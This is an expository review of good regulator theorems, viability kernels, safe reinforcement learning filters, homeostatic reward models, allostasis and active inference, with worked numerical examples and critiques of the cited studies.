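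Even if a regulator met all the assumptions, the theorem would describe only its behaviour. Two regulators with very different internal mechanisms can respond to every state in the same way. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that such theorems provide no evidence that agents need internal models, because their definition of a model includes systems that do not use one.

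Thobani directs the same criticism at the internal model principle, a result from control engineering. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), the principle applies to linear systems whose rules do not change over time. A controller can cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly, and keep doing so when the system varies a little, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller that cancels a steady hum needs a component that oscillates at the same frequency. An engineer could look for that component, whereas Conant and Ashby's theorem gives no comparable component to look for. But the component copies only the disturbance, and no equally general result covers nonlinear systems, which include nearly all living things.

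### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages, first dropping the assumption of perfect knowledge. His regulator receives an observation X that gives only partial information about the state S, and it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. P(S|X) is the probability of each state given the observation. If two observations lead to the same probabilities, the same response is best for both, and a regulator without needless variation will respond to both in the same way. It behaves as if it computed P(S|X) and chose its response from those probabilities alone.

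Wentworth was not sure whether this also holds for regulators that minimise entropy. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proved that it does. The entropy version is harder to prove because entropy depends on all the outcomes together, so each response can't be judged separately. For example, if a thermostat always produces 18 °C after one observation and 25 °C after another, the temperature still varies overall, even though it is always the same after a given observation.

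This repair still concerns only behaviour, since a list that paired each observation with a response would do just as well as a calculation. Wentworth's second stage therefore gives the regulator a memory. It receives X, stores something about it in a memory M, and loses access to X. It then receives a further piece of information, Y, which determines what it now has to achieve, and it chooses a response from M and Y alone. He assumed that:

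- the regulator's choices are optimal;
- the memory holds as little information as optimal choices allow;
- whenever two observations lead to different probabilities for S, there is some Y for which the best choices differ.

Under these conditions, two observations x₁ and x₂ leave the same memory if and only if P(S|x₁) = P(S|x₂). If the probabilities differ, some later task requires different choices, so the memories must differ. If they are the same, storing any difference would waste space. The memory therefore encodes only the probabilities of the system's states, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model".

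Suppose a scout looks at the clouds over the hills in the morning and has to advise her party about the river in the afternoon. If they will only ask whether to cross at the ford, she only needs to remember "yes" or "no". If they might ask her to accept or refuse a bet at any odds on any height of the water, she has to remember how probable each height is. She doesn't need to remember the shapes of the clouds in either case.

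An animal with several essential variables is in a similar position, because the best use of what it saw this morning depends on whether it is now cold, hungry or in danger. Wentworth's result gives some reason to expect such an animal to store information about its surroundings instead of ready-made responses. But no animal has needs so varied that every slight difference in probability would affect some later choice, so even an ideally efficient animal would keep only the distinctions that matter to its needs. A regulator that can always take a new measurement, as a thermostat can, doesn't need to store anything.

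### Shared information and attributed beliefs

Ruffini treats the world, W, and the regulator, R, as computer programs, and defines a model by what the two programs have in common. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that prints it. R is a good regulator if the world's output is less complex with R than without it, and Δ is the difference in bits. R contains a model of W if knowing R shortens the shortest description of W, and M is the number of bits saved.

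Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable from the start. He then proves that, given the output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If Δ is 20 bits and M is 5, for example, the limit is C divided by 32,768.

Ruffini concludes from this that a regulator with a large Δ very probably shares a lot of information with its world. The conclusion does not follow, because a great many improbable pairs can together be probable. For example, a world might print a long random string unless a switch is on, and a regulator might simply keep the switch on. Δ is then large, but the regulator shares almost no information with the world. Each such world is very improbable, but there is one for every such string.

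*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every good regulator, without requiring complete information or the simplest possible design. The theorem assumes that the agent and its environment change in discrete steps without randomness, and that an observer has chosen a set of good states for the two combined. For a thermostat, these might be the states in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. For an organism, they could be the states in which its body is within its limits, so Ashby's viability region fits the definition. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty collection of good states that the combined system never leaves once it is inside.

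The observer then interprets each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur alongside that internal state in the closed collection. Virgo and colleagues prove that the agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs meet two conditions. First, when the beliefs change after each action and sensor reading, they may become vaguer but must never rule out something that is still possible. Second, they must always imply that the goal is being met.

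A very simple thermostat shows how this works. It has two internal states, on and off. The room warms by one degree in each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, a sensor turns the heater on if the room is at 20 °C or below and off if it is at 21 or above. The following four combinations form a closed collection:

| Heater | Room temperature | After one step |
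|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | On, 20 °C |
| On | 20 °C | Off, 21 °C |
| Off | 21 °C | On, 20 °C |
| Off | 22 °C | Off, 21 °C |

An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. Suppose the heater is on. A reasoner who believed the room was at 19 or 20 would expect 20 or 21 after one step, and a reading of "21 or above" would then rule out 20. The thermostat switches off, and the "off" belief includes 21, as the interpretation requires. One reader objected to Harwood's theorem on the grounds that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. On Virgo and colleagues' definition it does have a model, but only in the sense that an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about the temperature.

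Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it keeps a door open, but it has only one internal state, so its supposed belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence, so in that case the interpretation captures something real. The theorem applies equally to both, and there is not yet a measure of how far a given regulator's model is from trivial. The observer must also decide where the agent ends, what its goal is and which closed collection to use. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

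The homeostat seems to lie between the doorstop and the detective. While its switches are at rest, they are as unchanging as a doorstop. After they adjust to a reversed connection, an observer could describe their new setting as a belief that the wiring is now of a kind that this setting can stabilise, although no part of the machine represents the wiring.

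## Which states can still be survived

An animal can have all its essential variables within their limits and still be certain to die. Its present state is then good but belongs to none of the closed collections that Virgo and colleagues' theorem requires.

Suppose an animal must keep its energy at 1 unit or more, each step uses 1 unit, and the only food is d steps away. The animal has to start with at least d + 1 units. If it starts with 3 units and the food is three steps away, it has 2 units after one step, 1 after two and 0 when it arrives. It had no way to survive from the start, although its energy stayed within the limit for the first two steps. With 4 units, it would have arrived with 1 and eaten.

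This complicates Ashby's requirement that critical states lie inside the limits. How early the warning has to come depends on the distance to food, which is not itself an essential variable. An animal that changes its behaviour when its energy falls to 3 will reach food in time if it is two steps away, but not if it is three. An animal searching blindly needs a wider margin, because a step in the wrong direction uses a unit of energy and lengthens the journey.

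### The viability kernel

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a general theory of such problems, viability theory, and published a book on it in 1991. Writers on the theory often call the viability region K. Its viability kernel is the set of states in K from which some course of action keeps the system in K indefinitely. If x_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action and f is the rule that gives the next state, then

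x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t),

and a state x₀ is in the kernel if some sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … keeps every x_t in K. From any state outside the kernel, the system will leave K in a finite time whatever anyone does. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this result to a lake and a neighbouring farm, so the limits need not be those of a living body.

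The kernel can be computed by repeated deletion. Start with all of K, delete every state from which no action leads to a remaining state, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

K₀ = K, K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k),

where Pre(S) is the set of states from which some action leads into S.

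To apply this to the example, suppose the animal can store at most 5 units of energy and is never more than five steps from the food. K then has 30 states. At each step the animal can move towards the food, move away or wait, and each of these uses 1 unit. At the food it can eat instead, which restores its energy to 5.

| Round | States deleted | Number deleted | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energy 1, one or more steps from food | 5 | 25 |
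| 2 | Energy 2, two or more steps away | 4 | 21 |
| 3 | Energy 3, three or more steps away | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | Energy 4, four or more steps away | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | Energy 5, five steps away | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | None | 0 | 15 |

The 15 states left are those with energy of at least d + 1. Each round extends the check by one step, so K_k contains the states from which the animal can survive the next k steps.

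Inside the kernel, an animal with energy E has E − d − 1 units to spare. Moving towards the food leaves the spare energy unchanged, waiting uses 1 unit of it and moving away uses 2. The kernel therefore restricts the animal's next move only near the kernel's edge, where the animal has fewer than 2 units to spare. An animal with none to spare must move straight towards the food.

If the procedure stops early, it leaves some doomed states in. After two rounds, 6 of the 21 remaining states are doomed. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes a more cautious method, which is to find any set of states that the system can always stay in. Every such set lies within the kernel. In the example, an animal at the food with 5 units can go on eating forever, so that single state is a safe but very cautious estimate of the kernel.

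Wang and Zhang prove that the procedure converges to the kernel under certain conditions, one of which is that the set of possible actions is closed and bounded. Without this condition, the procedure can fail to delete a state that is outside the kernel. Suppose an animal has to choose one of infinitely many trails, and trail n has enough food for exactly n steps. For any number of steps, some trail lasts that long, so no round deletes the starting state. But every trail runs out eventually, so the starting state is not in the kernel.

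The practical difficulty is the number of states. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

### Cells that are alive but doomed

Biologists' models contain the same kind of state. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, simulated a minimal metabolism in which a chemical A turns food F into more A and also decays. With square brackets for concentrations, it follows

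d[A]/dt = 0.5[F][A]² − 0.075[A]³ − [A].

The first term is the production of A, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. With food at 1.4, the amount of A in a cell settles at 7.57 if it starts above about 1.76 and declines to zero if it starts lower. If food stays below about 1.09, every cell dies.

Barandiaran and Egbert call a living cell's state "viable" if the cell will survive with food at its present level, "precarious" if the cell will die unless food increases, and "terminal" if food can no longer increase fast enough to save the cell, for instance because the membrane lets food in too slowly. For example, a cell with 1.5 of A and food at 1.4 is on course to die, but if food rose at once to 1.6, the threshold would drop to about 1.45 and the cell would recover. If the cell can find more food by moving, the viable and precarious states together correspond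 roughly to Aubin's kernel, and the terminal states lie outside it.

They also measured how serious a precarious state is by the smallest constant increase in food that would rescue the cell in time. Ashby's limits only separate alive from dead, so they don't measure how serious a state is.

In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) found a way to locate the boundary between survivable and doomed states without testing each state. One of their simulated cells contains two chemicals that help produce each other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the total exceeds 20. It has a stable resting state at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, a total of 18.5. By their equations, a cell that starts at 12 and 7.5 has a total of 19.5, which is rising by about 0.23 per unit of time. It would eventually settle at the resting state if it didn't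 burst first, within three units of time.

To find the dividing line, McShaffrey and Beer looked for the point on the upper limit where the total is neither rising nor falling, at about 14.8 and 5.2. A cell at this point just touches the limit and then recovers. They traced its path backwards in time to get a curve they call a mortality manifold, which separates the cells that burst from those that survive.

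They also let the cell move towards whichever food it needed more. They simulated a million starting states in each of nine places but missed two thin doomed regions, which the tracing method then revealed. Testing a system from many starting points can therefore miss states from which it cannot survive.

In a third model, two different cells affect each other's chemistry. Both can survive indefinitely together, but the first always dies if left alone. The second survives alone if its concentration is above 3.15 when the first dies. So whether a cell can survive from a given state can depend on whether the other cell is alive.

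The cells in McShaffrey and Beer's models follow fixed equations and cannot choose their actions. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015) points out that without control, Aubin's kernel reduces to the set of states from which the system survives on its own. A state that leads to death in these models might be survivable for a cell that could behave differently.

### When chance plays a part

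Chance can shrink the kernel or empty it. Suppose each of the foraging animal's steps has a 10 per cent chance of using 2 units instead of 1. An animal with 5 units that is two steps from food is certain to arrive alive. With 4 units its chance is 99 per cent, with 3 it is 81 per cent, and with 2 it is zero. An animal d steps from food needs at least 2d + 1 units to be certain of surviving, and only 9 of the original 15 states meet this condition.

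A predator might also have a 1 per cent chance of killing the animal at every step, whatever the animal does. The animal would then have at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps and no chance of surviving forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel for systems that involve chance as the states from which an agent can avoid failure at all times with probability 1. By this definition, the animal's kernel would be empty, so it would no longer separate states in which the animal is well fed from those in which it is starving.

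One solution is to weaken the requirement for viability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some way of behaving keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 10 per cent and T is 10, an animal at the food qualifies, because its chance of surviving all ten steps is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent. If T is 11, the chance falls to 89.5 per cent and no state qualifies. Whether the kernel contains any states can therefore depend on the designer's choice of T and δ.

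Another solution is to rank states by their chance of survival. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) calculates such probabilities backwards from the final step. Let p_t(x) be the best available chance of staying in K from step t to the final step T, starting from state x. It is zero if x is outside K. For states inside K,

p_T(x) = 1, p_t(x) = max over a of the average of p_{t+1}(next state).

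The deletion procedure asks whether any action leads to a remaining state, and this one asks which action gives the best average chance.

Ranking states by the chance of survival can lead an animal to maximize a variable that only has to stay within a limit. Suppose the animal could store any amount of energy and a step could occasionally use any amount. Each extra unit would then slightly improve its chance of survival, however much it had already stored. The limit on energy would still be 1, but an animal that always preferred the better chance would keep storing more, like the firms in Ashby's example that make their profits as large as possible. If it only had to reach a required probability of survival, such as 1 − δ, it could stop once it had stored enough to do so.

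The kernel calculated without noise can still be a useful guide when noise is present. McShaffrey and Beer note that noise makes every state in their models eventually fatal, so they compare expected lifetimes instead. In early work with low to moderate noise, the mortality manifold became a fuzzy band. Expected lifetimes changed steeply across the band and much less on either side.

Engineers often replace a constraint with a penalty for failure, which they subtract from the reward a learning agent tries to maximise. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that this can work perfectly if chance plays no part. If every doomed state leads to failure within some fixed time, any penalty above a certain finite size ensures that the best behaviour never leaves the kernel. The penalty may have to be very large if failure comes long after the system is doomed. For example,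 an agent that gives each future step 10 per cent less weight than the one before gives a failure 50 steps away only about 0.5 per cent of its full weight.

The proof does not extend to cases where the designer accepts some risk. In Massiani and colleagues' example, an agent can stay where it is or take an action that earns 1 point and then leads to failure. The designer will let the agent take the risky action 10 per cent of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so nothing makes the agent choose 10 per cent.

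### Keeping a controller inside a safe set

An engineer who knows the kernel can protect a system without redesigning its controller. A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would take the system out of the kernel. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* aims to prevent failures both during and after training. The homeostat's random search had no such protection. A filter would limit such a search to mistakes the system can recover from.

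Massiani and colleagues describe two established ways to build such protection. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates how close the system will come to failure on its best possible path. In the foraging example without chance, this margin is the animal's spare energy, E − d − 1, and the kernel is the set of states where the margin is zero or more. A backup controller takes over when the system is about to leave the kernel. Control barrier functions usually protect a smaller set that the engineer chose in advance. Both methods normally require a good model of the system.

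Wang and Zhang's method learns the kernel from recordings instead. In each round, they train a neural network to recognise states from which a recorded action led safely to a state kept in the previous round. A wrongly deleted state never comes back, and losing it can cause further wrong deletions, so they keep any state from which the recordings contain a long enough run of safe steps.

They tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a round obstacle in its way. They gave the method 200,000 recorded steps and compared the result with a kernel calculated from the car's equations. The method wrongly accepted 0.42 per cent of the states outside the kernel and wrongly rejected 0.62 per cent of those inside. An earlier method, FISOR, accepted none of the unsafe states but rejected 5.5 per cent of the safe ones, which might be preferable where a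 crash would do great harm.

Wang and Zhang then used what the method had learned to filter the actions of simulated robots and self-driving cars in 17 tasks. The filtered controllers stayed within the permitted average penalty for violations on every task, and had the lowest average penalty of the seven methods compared. Some violations still occurred. In one task, a car driving in a circle averaged a penalty of about 1.1 per run, against a limit of 10.

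The filter permits such failures because, when it rejects an action, it chooses whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, and that action may also be unsafe. The recordings show only what earlier controllers did, so if the only way to survive from some state is a manoeuvre that nobody recorded, the method has no evidence that the state is survivable.

### Where K comes from

All these methods need someone to specify K first. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025) found in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* that many computer models of cells never define death and the others use limits chosen case by case. Even biologists who study real cells have put the boundary in the wrong place. They used to think that a cell was committed to dying once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply its energy, became porous. Later work showed that a cell can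 recover if enough of its mitochondria survive.

Researchers have derived K from a system's own workings only in very simple cases. One is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, where squares on a grid turn on and off according to their neighbours. The glider is a pattern that travels across the grid, and the game's rules determine exactly which surroundings let it continue and which destroy it. McShaffrey and colleagues hope to extend this approach to simulated chemistry, but consider doing so for a real cell far out of reach.

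A designer usually specifies K for an artificial agent, and any error in K carries over into the kernel, however exact the calculation. If the foraging animal actually needs 2 units of energy to live, but the filter is built with a limit of 1, the filter would allow 15 states when the true kernel has only 10. The animal cannot survive in any of the other five.

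## Rewarding a learning agent for staying near healthy values

No animal starts out knowing its viability kernel. It has to find out from experience which actions keep it alive, and random search of the homeostat's kind takes too long in complicated surroundings. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, offers a faster method. A learning agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. It gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to more reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. If r_t is the reward at step t, the agent tries to maximise

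r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

In most applications the designer decides what earns a reward, and the same outcome always earns the same amount. A fixed reward doesn't suit animals, because a food pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) therefore derives the reward from the animal's internal state. It builds on the work of the American psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in the 1940s that things are rewarding when they relieve a need.

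### Drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin describe an internal state H by a list of variables, h₁ to h_N, such as temperature, glucose and hydration. Each variable has a set point, hᵢ*, which is its ideal value. The drive is a single number that measures how far the whole state is from the set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m).

If n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

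r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1}).

Suppose an animal has two variables, food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. A meal adds 3 units of food and no water.

| Animal | Food deficit before and after | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, slightly thirsty | 4, then 1 | 2 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| Hungry, very thirsty | 4, then 1 | 4 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| Full, slightly thirsty | 0, then a surplus of 3 | 2 | 4.0 | 9.8 | −5.8 |

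A hungry animal gets about half as much reward from the meal if it is also very thirsty. The meal is a punishment for a full animal, because eating it takes the food variable well past its set point.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) matched these properties to experiments. When each reward costs more effort than the last, rats persist longer if the portions are bigger or the rats are hungrier. Calcium deficiency reduces animals' appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The formula also makes an agent avoid risk, since one large deviation raises the drive by more than several small ones. All four matches require n > m > 1, and Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to produce them, so the matches are weaker evidence than predictions made in advance.

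Drive also differs from Ashby's criterion, by which an animal dies if even one variable leaves its limits. Suppose a deficit of 5 in either food or water is fatal. An animal with deficits of 4.9 in both is alive and has a drive of 34.0, while an animal with a food deficit of 5.5 and no thirst is dead and has a drive of 30.3. An agent that compared these states by drive alone would prefer the fatal one. Raising n gives the largest deviation more influence, and with n = 8 the fatal state would have the higher drive. For this to work in general, the designer has to scale the variables so that every limit is the same distance from its set point.

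### Why more reward means staying near the set points

Write D_t for the drive at step t. Each drive after the first enters the agent's total reward twice. The first step contributes −D₁ and the second contributes +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, D₂ contributes −γD₂ + γ²D₂, or −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Adding up all the steps gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀. If γ is less than 1, it can therefore increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of its later drives, which means staying near its set points.

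Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent starts with a drive of 10. If it goes straight to its set points and stays there, it earns 10. If its drive first rises to 20 and then falls to zero, it earns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. With γ = 1 it would earn 10 either way, because the later fall would fully offset the rise. The total would then depend only on the first and last states, so the agent would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour.

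Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable, but this need arises only because their model rewards changes in drive. An agent that received −D at every step of a finite life would lose reward at every step away from its set points, so it would avoid the detour even with γ = 1. Heavy discounting would also keep an animal from storing food for next winter, because it would give that winter almost no weight.

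Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the formula for a run that ends after T steps. The last drive enters the total only once, so it keeps its full weight:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1) D_T.

The final term equals what the agent would lose by staying in its last state forever. An agent that dies with a drive of 30 therefore loses no more than one that lives forever with a drive of 30, and an agent facing a long life at 40 would earn more by dying at 30. A designer who wants the agent to survive has to add a separate penalty for death.

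Learning can also be dangerous, because an animal that tries a fatal temperature dies before it can learn to avoid it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point with no prior knowledge and moved up or down one unit at a time. Early wandering usually brought an agent back before it had gone far, and the agent learned not to repeat each step that took it away. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of how animals avoid extremes they have never experienced. But a limit at 50 units would have killed at least one agent, and every step was reversible, so the simulation did not include states within the limits from which death was already unavoidable.

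### Acting before the disturbance arrives

Ashby's mechanisms mostly react to disturbances, but animals also prepare for those they have learned to expect. Keramati and Gutkin tested their model against a 1980 experiment in which researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. The researchers measured each animal's temperature four times over the next two hours. The drop was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers presented the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had evidently learned to warm themselves in response to the cue.

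Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents could either start to warm up at the cue or do nothing. They learned to warm up, and they overheated in the same way when the ethanol did not arrive.

The model also shows how much an animal should warm itself before an expected drop in temperature. If a cue predicts a drop of 2 °C and the drive is the square of the deviation from normal, an animal that waits falls 2 °C below normal and reaches a drive of 4. If it warms itself by 1 °C in advance, it goes 1 °C above normal and then 1 °C below, with a drive of 1 each time. Keramati and Gutkin prove that warming by half the expected drop is best when γ is slightly less than 1. When γ is exactly 1, every amount of warming gives the same total reward, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

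The result also depends on the drive growing faster than the deviation. If the drive were equal to the distance from normal, warming by 1 °C would raise it by 1 now and lower it by 1 later. Discounting would make the later reduction count for slightly less than the increase, so the best policy would be to wait.

### Water that does not reward

Critics of Hull's theory pointed out that relieving a need is sometimes not rewarding. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk that goes into their stomachs through a tube.

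A 1969 experiment shows the same thing with water. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key to get water by mouth. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key began to deliver water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group pecked the yellow key more and more, then less as their thirst eased. The second group never pecked it regularly. Yet when experimenters varied the share of water that went through the tube, the animals stopped after receiving the same total amount of water.

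Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that an animal uses taste to estimate how much a mouthful will relieve its need. The estimate determines the reward, so water with no taste gives no reward, though it still restores the body and ends the thirst. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, and why the brain's dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, before it is digested. The drawback is that the animal no longer maximises true drive reduction, so if its estimates are biased, maximising reward can move it away from its set points.

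Ashby's thirsty dogs stopped drinking after about the right amount, although no water reached their stomachs. This is a problem for the account because, in the model, their thirst would not have changed and they would have had no reason to stop.

Later work on animals gives the theory some support. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2022 mouse study that found a pathway carrying information about fluid balance from the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors the body's condition, to an area containing dopamine neurons. The mice could learn to prefer the fluid that rehydrated them better, so the body's response, as well as taste, affects learning.

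The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to the rewards of novelty and company remains a key challenge. They also say that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young.

### Allostasis

Allostasis is the view that the body regulates itself mainly by prediction, changing its set points to suit the demands it expects. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling is its best-known advocate. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts this with a reactive system, which restores a variable only after it has deviated. In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) connect such preparation with thought in general, because perception is confined to the present and an animal that can predict can avoid damage as well as repair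 it.

In the allostatic theory, an animal that expects cold raises its target temperature, so its present temperature is too low and it shivers. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the target stays the same, and the animal shivers because it has learned that doing so reduces its total deviation from the target. Keramati and Gutkin read the allostatic theory as allowing only reflexes in response to a cue that signals cold, whereas their model predicts that the animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth.

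An agent can develop a fever even if its set points stay fixed. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the best route back to health may make one variable worse for a while if this helps another to recover. Suppose an infection puts an immune variable 3 units from its set point, and it improves by 1 unit a day only while the body is 1 unit too warm. If the drive is the sum of the squared deviations, its daily values with a fever are 10, 5, 2 and 0, a total of 17. Without the fever, the drive is 9 every day, a total of 36 over the same four days. The fever makes the first day slightly worse but is much better overall.

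Behaviour that looks like a moving set point therefore does not prove that the set point moves. Even if it does move, this is consistent with Ashby as long as it stays within the limits. Hibernation is harder to reconcile with his account, because a body temperature that is safe in hibernation might kill the same animal when it is active. If so, the limits of one variable depend on the values of others, and no fixed list of upper and lower limits can describe the conditions in which the animal survives.

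An artificial agent can have a moving set point too. In the simulations of *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), homeostatic agents always aim for an energy level of 0.7, while in allostatic agents a stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol shifts the target. If an agent can influence its own set point, it can reduce its drive and earn reward by moving the target towards its present state, so a starving agent could be rewarded without eating.

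### Active inference

Active inference explains the same behaviour without reward. It is part of the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference agent acts to avoid states that are improbable for its kind of creature, such as being out of water for a fish. If p(H) is the probability of finding such a creature in internal state H, the surprise of that state is −ln p(H).

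Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own theory by proposing that

p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H)).

Surprise and drive then differ only by a constant, so reducing one reduces the other. A state with a drive of 2 is about 7.4 times less probable than a state at the set points. This equivalence is not evidence for either theory, because almost any drive function can be turned into probabilities this way. It also requires the probable states to be the healthy ones. If most wild mice were underfed, hunger would be unsurprising for a mouse but still bad for it. Keramati and Gutkin deal with this by taking the probabilities from the range of states that evolution has selected.

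An active inference agent chooses between plans by estimating how well each would go. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, use the standard score for a plan π, which the agent tries to make small:

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C)] + E[H(P(o|s))].

The first term, risk, measures how much the observations o that the agent expects under the plan differ from those it prefers. The preferences C are expressed as probabilities. If the agent gives "full" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" a probability of 0.1, a plan certain to leave it full has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1, while one certain to leave it hungry has a risk of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty that would remain about the observations if the agent knew the true state s. Minimising it favours plans that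 give the agent clear information.

A well-known objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there, where nothing unexpected happens. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, gives the reply that organisms also try to resolve uncertainty, which they cannot do by sitting in the dark. The risk term also gives the agent a reason to leave a dark room without food, because it will get hungry there and its preferences assign hunger a low probability.

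This answers the objection for any creature with bodily needs, but only because someone has put those needs into the preferences. Specifying P(o|C) is the same kind of design choice as specifying set points. If the dark room had a reliable supply of food, only the drive to gain information would make the agent leave.

Grimbly and colleagues tested active inference agents on a six-by-six grid with food and water. An agent died if it neglected its hunger or thirst, and a third need, air, ran down while it stood on water. One kind of agent read each of its four internal signals correctly 65 per cent of the time. A second kind had the same total accuracy but focused on whichever need seemed most urgent, reading that need's signal correctly 90 per cent of the time and the others about 57 per cent. Across 11 layouts, the second kind survived 41 per cent of their 60-step trials, compared with 20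 per cent for the first. Agents that focused on their least urgent need did worse than both.

The experiment shows that an agent with several needs benefits from watching the most pressing one closely. All the learning agents used active inference, so the results do not show that it is better than homeostatic reward.

### A network that regulates its own learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) applied homeostasis to a neural network's ability to learn. They objected that earlier designs, including Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, had kept arbitrary quantities within bounds, and that the system itself was unaffected when those quantities went out of bounds. In their design, the network's mistakes can damage its own learning.

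The network classifies pictures of handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example, starts at 0.005. The digits 0 to 4 can lower this rate and the digits 5 to 9 can raise it. At every hundredth picture, the network decides whether to accept the effect of the digit it thinks it has seen:

1. It makes a copy of itself with the changed learning rate and another with the present rate.
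2. It trains both on up to 100 recent pictures and compares their accuracy.
3. It accepts the change only if the changed copy does better.

Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that pictures of a 0 might be labeled "nine" and pictures of a 9 "zero". They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random, and ran each test 20 times.

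With no swaps, the constant network was slightly more accurate. The homeostatic network stayed close behind it up to about ten swaps per pass through the training pictures. At 500 swaps, or one for every 100 pictures, the constant network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When calm and unstable periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate quickly in the unstable periods but lowered it slowly afterwards.

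The gain under rapid change is large, but it may not come from homeostasis. The network has no set point or limits for its learning rate. It changes the rate when a trial on recent pictures shows that a change would help, and a designer could give any network the same trial without letting the digits interfere. A higher constant rate might also have coped better with 500 swaps. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with one trained using Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the size of each weight update.

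Tiwari's results raise a similar doubt. The agent balances a pole on a cart and learns faster when a "stress" signal rises. After 500 attempts, gravity roughly tripled and the pole's weight doubled. The agent recovered within about 50 more attempts, while an ordinary agent never recovered. But the ordinary agent's learning rate had by then fallen almost to zero, as scheduled, so it had little chance of adapting to any change.

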